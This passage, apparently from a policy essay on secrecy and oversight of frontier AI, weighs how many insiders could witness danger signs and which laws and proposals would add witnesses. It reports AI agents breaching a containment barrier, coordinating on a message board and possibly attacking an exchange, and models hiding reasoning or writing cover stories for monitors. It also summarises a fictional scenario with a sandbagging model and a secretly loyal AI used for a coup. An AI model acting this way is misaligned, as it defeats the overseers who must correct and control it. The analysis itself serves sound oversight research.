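OpenAI later said its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models began the same day, and it ended the pause on 1 October. It responded much faster in September than in the spring and summer, when eight weeks passed between a team first seeing an agent use a message board and OpenAI shutting the agents down. However, in September OpenAI was already on alert and the incident was much smaller. It published a technical report on 25 September, five days after the incident.

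The episode supports watching agents closely, since the barrier meant to contain the agent failed. It also shows why a company needs people who can tell what a flag means. Computers routinely send requests to DNS resolvers, so a reviewer with fifty flags to get through could easily dismiss a flag about one.

That same week, Transluce, an independent AI research firm, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. If Transluce was right, it had found a danger sign without access to OpenAI's transcripts, using traces the agent left elsewhere. This method only works when agents reach systems outside the company, so outsiders would find no trace of an agent that sabotaged an internal experiment.

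Monitoring can also have gaps because researchers move their work. In August, OpenAI restricted the use of its Astra models to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra in the training workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. The researchers were not necessarily avoiding supervision, since they had computing power available and other projects to run. But if a company closely monitors only its strongest models, much of the work may move to models it monitors less.

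### Models that reveal less of their reasoning

Monitors work best on agents that write down what they are thinking. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's evaluations of Astra showed a substantial decline in how much its chain of thought could reveal about misbehaviour. Outside safety experts have warned of the same problem, and OpenAI accepts that it could get worse, because more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

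A model may show less of its reasoning because it no longer needs to write out the steps, much as a practised mathematician skips lines of algebra. Whether or not the model is hiding anything, a monitor has less reasoning to check.

OpenAI's classifiers, which read a model's internal activity, may make up for some of the loss because they do not depend on what the model writes. But they are harder to use. When the July agent wrote that it should continue because its peers were doing the same, anyone at OpenAI could have understood it. A high classifier score means little to someone who does not know how the classifier works, and even a specialist may not be able to say what the model was planning.

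An agent that did the same thing without writing down its reasons would leave a list of commands, most of which would look like ordinary work. A reviewer would have to infer the plan from the commands and know the systems well enough to see that something was wrong.

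## The argument against training AGI in secret

As agents take over more of the research, a company needs fewer people to build its next model and can share the results with fewer people. Daniel Kokotajlo included this point in his April 2025 argument against secret development, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the AI Futures Project. OpenAI had hired him after he wrote a forecast of AI progress that turned out fairly accurate, but he could not speculate freely in public while he worked there, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group.

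### From AGI to a few dozen judges

Kokotajlo uses "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, to mean an AI system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He thinks there is a good chance that a company will train one before the end of the decade.

He expects the company to hide it for some months. In 2025 he guessed that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it. The leaders of an AGI project would want a longer delay because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government shutdown. Meanwhile they would use the system to build stronger ones. If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month delay would hide progress that would otherwise take five years.

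AGI would also let them do this with fewer people. Kokotajlo contrasts an AGI project with two secret Google projects, a censored search engine for China (Dragonfly) and a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage (Maven). Employees protested after both became public in 2018, and Google dropped them. An AGI project could give much of the work to AI systems, which have no colleagues outside the project to tell.

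As a result, "only a few dozen people" would be responsible for making the AI trustworthy and for finding out whether it was. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to act on. Suppose a model behaved well but might be pretending. Engineers could perhaps redesign it so that people could read its thoughts, but this would take a lot of money and time and make the model much less capable. The group would have to decide whether the redesign was worth it, and would hesitate to consult outside experts because each one might leak.

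Kokotajlo argues that even a project leader with bad intentions would want to tell the president about the project. If the president did not know, a whistleblower might alarm the White House into stopping it. A president who had already agreed to keep the technology from China would instead think "Traitor!" of the whistleblower. The White House could then help prevent leaks or discredit them, and Kokotajlo doubts that other parts of the government could stop the project without the president. This lowers p in the formula given earlier, because a witness can no longer count on the most powerful person who might have acted.

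Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned AGI that the small group believes to be trustworthy. Some faults would lead a system to hide them, and he expects hurried, automated development to produce at least a few of these. He compares AI with SpaceX's Starship rocket, whose early versions kept blowing up even though engineers could run detailed simulations based on known physics. The engineers could correct their mistakes and try again. AI developers have no comparable theory and might not get a second try with a system that resisted correction. Kokotajlo also gave rough odds for different kinds of misalignment, but they add up to 95% and do not match his list of categories, so they indicate little beyond his general pessimism.

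If the AGI turned out to be aligned, the same few people would have unprecedented power. Even well-meaning leaders might fear being put on trial for their earlier recklessness, and could ask the AI how to avoid it.

The argument could still hold if some of its steps were wrong. For example, if a company hid AGI from the president too, the judgement would still be left to very few people. But if automation did not let a small group build AGI, most of the rest of the argument would fail.

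### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind about openness

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would set off a race, which someone would win by neglecting safety or by using AGI to seize power. He hoped that responsible people would build AGI first. By 2025 he had concluded that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that the Chinese government would find out about a secret project anyway. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He had also come to think that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power.

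He now wants a middle course between publishing a model's weights and hiding its existence. The weights would stay locked up, but the public would know what the best systems could do, and outside scientists could study them. He makes four proposals:

- Chief executives should state publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it.
- Once a company's models reach a certain score on chosen tests, it should publish its best internal results for every important ability.
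- At least 10,000 outside researchers should be able to use every model that the company still uses internally. The company would monitor them, and they could not copy the weights.
- The company should publish a safety case and keep it up to date. Employees should be free to criticise it on social media without asking permission.

The first three would mainly create witnesses outside the company. The fourth would help employees, who could compare the published safety case with what they had seen. It would also remove some of the uncertainty that Korbak, Wang and Balesni described after OpenAI fired them. But an employee who was free to say that the safety case was wrong might still not be allowed to publish the transcript that showed why.

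Kokotajlo was less sure of these measures than of the problem. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), his group went further in July 2026 and proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. The plan calls for slower research and more transparency from AI companies, and would spread power across more companies and countries.

### How AI 2027 plays out the argument

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In January 2027 it is training a model, Agent-2, which it has designed to keep learning indefinitely. The safety team finds that the model might be able to copy itself to other computers and evade detection if it escaped. OpenBrain decides not to release it. A footnote lists who knows its full capabilities:

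| Group | People with access |
|---|---|
| OpenBrain researchers who make models more capable | 140 |
| OpenBrain security, monitoring and control staff | 25 |
| OpenBrain teams that assess dangerous capabilities | 15 |
| OpenBrain alignment researchers | 10 |
| OpenBrain executives | 10 |
| White House officials | 15 |
| Officials from the Defense and Energy Departments and the federal cybersecurity agency | 30 |
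| US AI Safety Institute staff | 5 |

That makes 250 people, with several Chinese spies among them. If all 250 could recognise a danger sign, and each had a 0.5% chance of reporting it, as assumed earlier, the chance of a report would be 71%. If only the ten alignment researchers could recognise it, the chance would be about 5%.

In May 2027 the Defense Department requires security clearances for everyone working on OpenBrain's models. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and staff who sympathise with AI safety, who it fears will blow the whistle. It can do without them because so much of the work is automated. One spy remains until August, when the government wiretaps the staff. Britain's AI safety institute learns nothing, because OpenBrain had promised to share models with it before deployment but defined deployment as release outside the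 company.

In September an older model, Agent-3, finds signs that its successor, Agent-4, is sabotaging safety research. Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when engineers add random noise to its workings, which suggests it had been doing them badly on purpose. Tools that read its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. Each anomaly could have a harmless explanation, but the alignment researchers collect them in a memo and ask the company to stop using Agent-4. Managers hesitate because a Chinese rival is two months behind.

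In October someone leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company to oversee the company's work. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, the company makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs, and managers ignore the alignment team's later memos. Humanity eventually loses control. In the other, the company slows down. AI systems still do most of the intellectual work, but *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* explains that people have to read and argue about the experiment reports and safety cases because they do not fully trust the AIs.

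The scenario is fiction that Kokotajlo helped write, so it is not evidence for his argument, but it shows that he does not expect secrecy to be perfect. Ten alignment researchers who had just lost an argument about the fate of the world would have a far higher chance of leaking than the 0.5% assumed above. In the worse ending, their warning reaches the public, Congress and the people in charge, and still fails by a couple of votes. More witnesses might have helped, but only if they had brought stronger evidence.

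In AI 2027, an AI system is also one of the witnesses. Agent-3 is assigned to test Agent-4, and its findings reach the researchers, whereas the agents in the July 2026 attack had no such assignment and told nobody. AI 2027 assumes that by then models no longer reason in readable text, and its authors said the story would be considerably more hopeful if they did. The loss of readable reasoning in OpenAI's Astra models is a step towards that. The scenario's dates may be too early, however. In July 2025 its authors added a year and a half to their median forecast for when an AI could match the best human programmers, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

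### AI workers who replace people who might refuse

Kokotajlo worries mostly about an AI that disobeys. *AI-Enabled Coups*, written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, is about the danger of AI that obeys the wrong person.

People who seize power have always needed others to cooperate. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on an AI risk podcast, Davidson gives the example of Ghana. Military rulers there handed power back to a more democratic government because discontent was widespread and the country could not function without the people who opposed them. If AI systems could have done those people's jobs, the rulers would not have needed to give way.

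Replacing engineers with AI would also remove potential witnesses. Today, a leader who wanted to develop weapons secretly would need engineers, any of whom might reveal the project, but Forethought describes AI systems doing the research and eventually the manufacturing without them. Leaders could also tell a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests, so that outside evaluators would underestimate its capabilities and find nothing to report.

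Davidson suggests that a coup plotter might need only 10% of AI systems to be secretly loyal if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. Training models to stay out of politics and never contact outsiders might therefore stop them from helping with a coup but also from reporting one. Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup, but this faces the earlier objection that a model allowed to contact outsiders is harder to contain.

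They also want people to keep their influence over AI development even after a company could replace them. If information is too dangerous to publish, they would share it with a significant number of employees, legislators from all the main parties, government safety institutes and independent auditors. A leader would find it harder to silence all these people than a few dozen colleagues, and the opposition party, at least, would have a motive to speak.

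All of this assumes much more capable AI than existed in April 2025, and the most extreme cases also assume robots that can replace soldiers. AI companies still have many employees who could refuse an improper order. But a chief executive's improper order about training the next model would not require robots, and AI agents already do much of that work.

### Proposals for a single government project

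A US congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sets out four priorities and seven safety features for an AGI project under direct government control. One priority is to keep assessing how hard alignment is and whether the project is on track to solve it. That would be difficult to do well if everyone allowed to make the assessment depended on the project for their job.

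Forethought sees advantages in a single project. It would have no domestic rivals to race against, could spend more on safety, and could protect its weights better. But it would know far more than anyone else about how to hide a secret loyalty in a model and how to find one. Outsiders could not check its work properly, and its own checks would rely on AI systems that might be compromised. It would also have little commercial reason to release its best models. Forethought would avoid centralisation unless other risks required it, and in that case would want legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project.

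A single project would probably be classified, so a witness would face the legal barriers that surrounded Stellar Wind. It would also end the informal scrutiny that comes from researchers changing employers. A researcher who is unhappy at one AI company can now move to another and compare what they saw at each, within the limits of confidentiality agreements, but someone who left the only project would have to leave the field.

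The public argument over government control has mostly concerned who should own the technology. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in October 2026, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country cannot leave to oligarchs. Adam Thierer disagrees in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published in June, and places such proposals in a long history of calls for political control of new technology. Neither public nor private ownership guarantees more witnesses. Nationalisation could bring in inspectors general and congressional committees, but the officials who ran Stellar Wind hid it from most of those overseers for years. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Such analogies could, for example, make wartime secrecy seem a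 natural part of any large national project.

### What insiders disclosed in November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Mills reported for Axios that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. The most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the monitors. Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models altogether.

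Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicised what their best systems could do, although Kokotajlo had expected companies to closely guard the existence of such systems. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. OpenAI had published hundreds of mathematical results produced with an unreleased model's help. Anyone who followed the news knew that these models existed and roughly how strong they were at mathematics.

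The government has not behaved as he predicted either. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in June it forced the company to disable its newest ones. A president this hostile to a company might welcome a whistleblower from it. Agents do much of the research, but neither company has cut its research staff to anywhere near a few dozen.

These events test only the early part of Kokotajlo's argument. According to Mills, the internal models were not yet far better than people in nearly every field. Kokotajlo expects secrecy to tighten as companies reach AGI. Relations between the White House and AI companies could also improve quickly if both came to see the technology as a decisive military advantage.

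His forecast is more accurate if it is about evidence of danger. A published proof does not show how the model behaves when a sandbox blocks it from reaching its goal. The Axios report described no particular test or transcript, so a reader cannot tell whether a model that was "difficult to contain" broke out in one run in ten or one in ten thousand, or whether the test left it any legitimate way to succeed. At least some people inside the companies could look this up, but outsiders learned that insiders were alarmed and had to guess whether they were right.

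The number of sources gives a very rough check on the reporting rate used earlier. If the two companies have about 10,000 employees in total, which is a guess, two dozen sources would be about 0.2% of them. But some sources may not have been employees, and some employees may have kept quiet only because nobody asked them. The rate for reports that include evidence is probably even lower, because those reports are riskier to make.

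OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back. If the companies kept their best models for internal use, they would protect the public from people who might misuse the models. But they would also lose the outside users and researchers who find faults after a release, and employees would become almost the only possible witnesses.

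### Whether openness would help rivals and thieves

The most obvious drawback of Kokotajlo's proposals is that competitors would learn from the disclosed information. In the AI Futures Project essay, he answers that China will get most of this information by spying, and that a safety case is little help in building a model faster. He also expects company leaders and officials to exaggerate the drawback because secrecy is in their interest.

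This argument applies better to China than to other American companies, which have no intelligence service. A table of internal test results could show those companies that an expensive approach was worth copying, and help them persuade investors to fund it. Some of the 10,000 researchers would probably work for a rival or a foreign government, and could use the model's answers to train an imitation. Monitoring and limits on use would make this harder. A safety case could also reveal more than Kokotajlo suggests, since an honest one for Astra might have had to describe the technique that made its reasoning harder to read.

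If companies are already racing as hard as they can, learning of a rival's breakthrough gives them little room to speed up. But several company leaders said in 2026 that they were willing to slow down, and news of a breakthrough might change their minds. Companies would also be unlikely to keep to an agreed limit unless they could tell whether the others were keeping to it, and for that they would need much of the information that Kokotajlo wants published.

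### Whether the secret would come out anyway

A secret project would only have to stay hidden until its leaders no longer needed secrecy, though large projects tend to leak and AI companies have been leaking steadily. In *AI 2027*, about nine months pass between the decision to withhold Agent-2 and the leak of the memo. By then, AI systems are making a year's progress in a week. Stellar Wind stayed out of the press for four years, even though far more people were on its access list.

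AI workers would also be easier to keep quiet than people. A company can record everything an agent writes, erase its memory and cut off its internet access, though OpenAI's agents showed in July that cutting off access can fail. A new data centre is hard to hide, but a satellite photograph doesn't show whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to design the next model. Kokotajlo concedes that he would be wrong about secrecy if AGI had to learn from millions of conversations with customers.

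A leak also might not convince anyone. If an employee warns that a model has become frighteningly capable, people may take the warning as advertising. To be believed, the employee would need documents, which are the hardest thing to get out safely.

A better reason to doubt that companies would hide AGI is that they profit from announcing progress, which helps them attract investors, customers and staff. Anthropic has also since become a public company that reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The events of 2026 support this objection. But a company can publicize one model while hiding another. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain announces in July that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of the model it uses itself. Outside evaluators get a week with the mini version and find that it could help amateurs make biological weapons. Their findings are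 accurate but concern a model that OpenBrain no longer depends on.

### Whether a small group of experts would judge better

A few specialists with full access might reach a better decision than thousands of people with partial information. For example, a handful of physicists correctly judged that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. In *AI 2027*, the public debate after the leak is angry and confused, and foreign propaganda makes it worse.

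Kokotajlo accepts that the same small, biased group would still make the decisions, but he wants many more people to study the models and criticise the reasoning. He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. Experts on an AGI project would also have no calculation like the physicists' to settle the matter, and their careers would depend on the system they were judging.

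It is less clear that there have to be as many as 10,000 outsiders, a figure he does not explain. METR's three investigators needed only a few weeks to discover that OpenAI had given them less than a third of the relevant activity. If each outside specialist had an independent 1% chance of finding a particular fault in a model, 300 of them would find it 95% of the time, and the other 9,700 would add little except more chances of theft. If each had only a 0.1% chance, 300 would find it 26% of the time, while 10,000 would almost certainly find it.

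## Rules and proposals that would keep more people informed

No law in force comes close to Kokotajlo's proposal to let in 10,000 outside researchers. The main state and European rules on frontier AI protect employees who already know of a danger, or require the company to send officials a summary of its risks. These rules give hardly any more people access to the evidence. Some proposals would give more people access, and the most ambitious is a draft bill in Congress that would station government evaluators inside AI companies.

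### Whom California's SB 53 protects

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its whistleblower section, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

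A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

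The company may not punish an employee for making such a report or use a contract to prevent one. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share the reports it receives with their officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone accused in the report.

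These protections are strong but cover only a small group, defined by people's jobs rather than by what they have seen. A safety researcher who tests models for deception is clearly covered, but an engineer who finds the agents' message board while repairing a crashed server may not be. SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for that engineer, but that law protects reports of lawbreaking, and a danger may break no law. SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. An employee could often report a danger as a breach of the framework, if they knew the framework well enough to recognize one.

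The section refers only to employees, so it would probably not protect someone like Greenblatt, who worked in OpenAI's offices as a contractor for METR.

SB 53 also does not help staff who lack access to restricted information. A company may not stop covered employees from disclosing what they know, but managers can still leave a safety researcher off an access list. The researcher then has nothing to report, despite keeping every right the act gives.

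The section also protects disclosures only to recipients on a set list, which does not include journalists or outside evaluators. Korbak, Wang and Balesni probably counted as covered employees at OpenAI, but the section would not have protected them for describing a danger to an outside safety researcher.

### What California's officials learn

SB 53 also covers developers' internal use of their own models. A large developer's published framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

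This informs only a few more people. The office must restrict the reports to staff with "a specific need to know", and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Those staff see the company's conclusions but not the transcripts or test results behind them, so they have no way to notice if the company has missed a danger sign or explained it away.

A developer may redact the documents it publishes to remove trade secrets and anything that would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could therefore check the redactions later, which has some value but wouldn't help someone trying to prevent an accident.

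Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Members of the public can also report one, though the office is required to review only the developers' reports. An outside research firm such as Transluce might report an incident as a member of the public.

However, the definition of an incident is narrow. The July attack on Hugging Face did no known harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. It might still qualify if the agents used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls in a way that showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", but a company's lawyers could dispute this for a long time.

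The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A secrecy clause in a Pentagon contract might therefore override the duty to report, and California would not get reports on the projects that the fewest people have access to.

### New York, the European Union and three shared gaps

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares SB 53 with three other sets of rules as they stood in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, has nearly the same provisions on internal use as SB 53, including confidential quarterly summaries. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to register with the state every two years. But it had no whistleblower section, so it did not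 increase the number of people who would know about dangers or protect the employees and contractors who already did. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, a developer must report serious incidents at any stage of a model's life, even if it never releases the model. The most detailed reports, with test results and descriptions of what a model can do, are due only when the developer puts the model on the market. For a model kept in-house, officials mainly receive a high-level description of the developer's safety procedures. A separate EU directive on whistleblowers provides most of the protection from retaliation, and it also covers contractors. Neither the code nor the directive gives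 anyone a right to be granted access to a secret project.

Kwon and Casper found three gaps common to the rules they studied. One is unclear or incomplete coverage of models used inside the company. SB 53 and RAISE both require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively." The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill they also studied, would prohibit deploying a model that breaks the bill's rules, but it defines deployment as release outside the company.

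Another gap is in the timing of reports, because the company decides which changes are large enough to require a new one. It might assess a model in January, then retrain it a little every day in February while connecting it to more internal tools. By March the system could be very different without any single change having triggered a new report.

The most important gap for witnesses is that officials cannot ask for evidence they do not know exists. The Senate bill would let them demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But officials learn where to look from the users, researchers and journalists who use and study released models, and these people have no access to a model used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper conclude that whistleblower protections are essential because insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations. If so, the number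 of insiders also matters, and none of these rules sets a minimum.

### Publishing the size of the access list

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list questions for developers to answer about models that do important internal work. The questions include who has access, with the approximate number of employees and their seniority. They also include what proportion of changes to the training pipeline (the code and data that produce the next model) a human expert reviews, and how.

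Publishing these figures would let outsiders estimate roughly how large n can be, which they now have to guess. A low review rate would also reveal that nobody looks at most of what the agents do, even if the access list is long. But publishing the figures would not create any new witnesses. The public would learn that 40 people can use a model, but not what those people have seen.

Charnock and colleagues want the access figure mainly for judging two other risks: that an insider will misuse or steal a model, and that a few people will gain too much control over it. A security specialist might praise a company for cutting its access list from 200 people to 40, but the same cut should alarm someone worried about concentrated power or about having fewer people able to give warnings. The figure would be more useful if it also showed how many people on the list work on safety and how many report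 to someone other than the project's leader.

The developer would control most of what became public. Charnock and colleagues would let it publish summaries and give sensitive details, such as which employees have access, to regulators or trusted evaluators. They suggest a new report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. They picked four disclosures to start with because these offer large benefits with few drawbacks. The four include the review rate but not the access figure.

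Publishing both figures would do little harm to security, since a thief gains almost nothing from knowing that a list has 40 names on it. The figures are harder to trust, because an expert who approves fifty changes in an hour raises the review rate as much as one who reads all fifty. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily check such a report without access to the models and the systems around them. They also warn that having to publish may discourage a company from examining its own practices closely.

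Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, was among the first to propose bodies to oversee the internal use of AI. It did so in its April 2025 paper *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which Balesni co-wrote before his time at OpenAI. Whether such a body increases the number of people able to report dangers depends on who its members are and what information they receive. It adds no one if all its members are executives who are already on the access list. Outside members would add a few people, though they could also leak information.

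But a committee usually sees only what managers put on its agenda. OpenAI had three bodies responsible for safety when it fired the researchers, and the researchers still felt they had to publish the letter they had sent to those bodies. Managers would find it much harder to withhold information from a committee whose members could open any transcript and question any employee without first asking the project's leader.

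### Evaluators inside the company

Other dangerous industries have long used a more direct method, on-site inspection. Kwon and Casper point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear facilities with real-time access to monitoring data. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for "independent examiners on the inside" of AI companies, modelled on the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants. It adds that the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories to oversee weapons production, whereas outside AI researchers usually arrive after something has gone wrong.

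The draft SAFE AI Act would bring this approach to AI. Three members of Congress, one of them a Republican, released an outline of it on 19 November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are deployed, whether internally or externally. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

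Embedded evaluators would add to the number of people able to report dangers, and they would arrive before a company started relying on a model for its own research. The commerce secretary would be an obvious person for them to warn, since the secretary could block a dangerous model's release.

The draft would let CAISI, the government's main tester of commercial models, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could also set a more modest requirement, such as having a person read a certain share of the changes that agents make to training code. Of the measures discussed here, this one deals most directly with work that no person sees.

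One practical weakness of the draft is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for what Sam Altman calls a "true automated AI researcher".

The other weakness is that testing a model before deployment covers less than observing a company's work. An evaluator who saw only a finished model could have missed the notes that OpenAI's agents left one another during training, but might have caught them with access to the training logs.

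A resident evaluator also needs an automatic place on every project's access list. Otherwise the company could let the evaluator work on site without ever mentioning a secret project, much as the White House kept Stellar Wind from the NSA's own inspector general. The government could also keep a private evaluator out of a classified project by withholding a clearance. Government evaluators could get clearances more easily, but their superiors could keep their findings secret.

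Outside evaluators already visit the companies under voluntary arrangements. In early 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their strongest internal models for the first risk assessment to span several companies. David Rein of METR also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company's staff had missed. But such visits are temporary, and the company decides whether to arrange another.

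Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators and OpenAI's commitment to take in outside safety auditors would both go further than such visits. Hashim and colleagues report that by early December, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If the companies comply, however, the auditors they hire will depend on them for the next contract.

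In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and more than a dozen other organisations wrote that the laboratories' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). Their minimum demands included mandatory independent audits, and they listed whistleblower protections as a further measure that deserved attention. Giving audits priority makes sense if the main problem is a shortage of witnesses, though auditors will also depend on employees to tell them where to look.

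METR's experience supports the objection, since both OpenAI and Anthropic limited what it could publish. A law could give an auditor the right to see everything and to say publicly that something was wrong, while the company kept its technical secrets out of the published report.

### A worked comparison

In a hypothetical company of 3,000 employees, 40 have access to a secret project, and six of those 40 work on safety. During training, the model starts to do badly on certain tests deliberately. All 40 can see the results, but only the six would recognise them as a danger sign. The other 34 would assume that the test was broken. With six witnesses, the reporting formula and the 0.5% rate used earlier give about a 3% chance of at least one report.

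| Measure | Witnesses | Chance of a report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3% |
| Quarterly summaries to officials, or a published access figure | 6 | 3% |
| Legal protection that doubles each witness's chance of reporting | 6 | 6% |
| Three outside specialists, on an oversight body or a visit | 9 | 4% |
| Four resident evaluators | 10 | 5% |
| Teaching the other 34 people to recognise the sign | 40 | 18% |

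Legal protection helps more here than the outside specialists or the residents do. In a group this small, doubling each person's willingness to report helps about as much as doubling the number of witnesses. The comparison assumes that legal protection would double willingness, but a law may do much less for someone who expects the whole industry to stop hiring them.

Teaching the 34 to recognise the sign works best, but none of the laws or proposals above requires it. Feynman did the same thing at Oak Ridge when he insisted on explaining the physics to people who already worked beside the uranium. Nobody new gains access, so teaching adds almost no security risk. The lessons would not work on everyone, but if only half of the 34 learned to recognise the sign, the chance that someone reports would still be 11%. Teaching all 34 and adding legal protection that doubled each person's chance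 of reporting would raise it to 33%.

The table is unfair to the outsiders, however. The 0.5% rate suits an employee who risks a career by speaking, whereas an evaluator's job is to report. Suppose that a team of outsiders has a 50% chance of delivering a warning about any danger sign it sees. The team counts as one witness in this version, because its members share an office and write a single report. The result then depends mostly on how much they get to see:

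- An oversight body that sees a tenth of the evidence raises the chance of a report from 3% to 8%.
- Visiting evaluators who see 30% of it, about the share of relevant activity that METR had at first, raise it to 18%.
- Residents who see 80% raise it to 42%.
- Residents whom the company leaves off the access list leave it at 3%.

These percentages are invented, and different ones would change the order. But they show why a right of access matters more than team size. Doubling the number of residents would do little if they all read the same logs and answered to the same official.

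Now suppose that agents do the work in this example, and that the danger sign is in an agent's change to the training code, which nobody will notice unless a human expert reviews it. If experts review 30% of such changes, the chance of a report with no other measure in place falls from 3% to 0.9%. Reviewing 90% raises it to 2.7%. A rule on human oversight, which CAISI could set under the SAFE AI Act, would therefore multiply the effect of every other measure in the table.

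The same formula gives a rough estimate of the security risk. If each person on the list has a 0.1% chance of stealing the project's secrets in a given year, the chance that at least one of 40 does so is 3.9%. Adding four resident evaluators raises it to 4.3%, while giving all 3,000 employees access would raise it to 95%. A company can therefore reasonably refuse to open a project to everyone, but it has little excuse for refusing four evaluators. The added risk would be even smaller if the evaluators could read the records only on the company's own machines and had no way to copy the weights.
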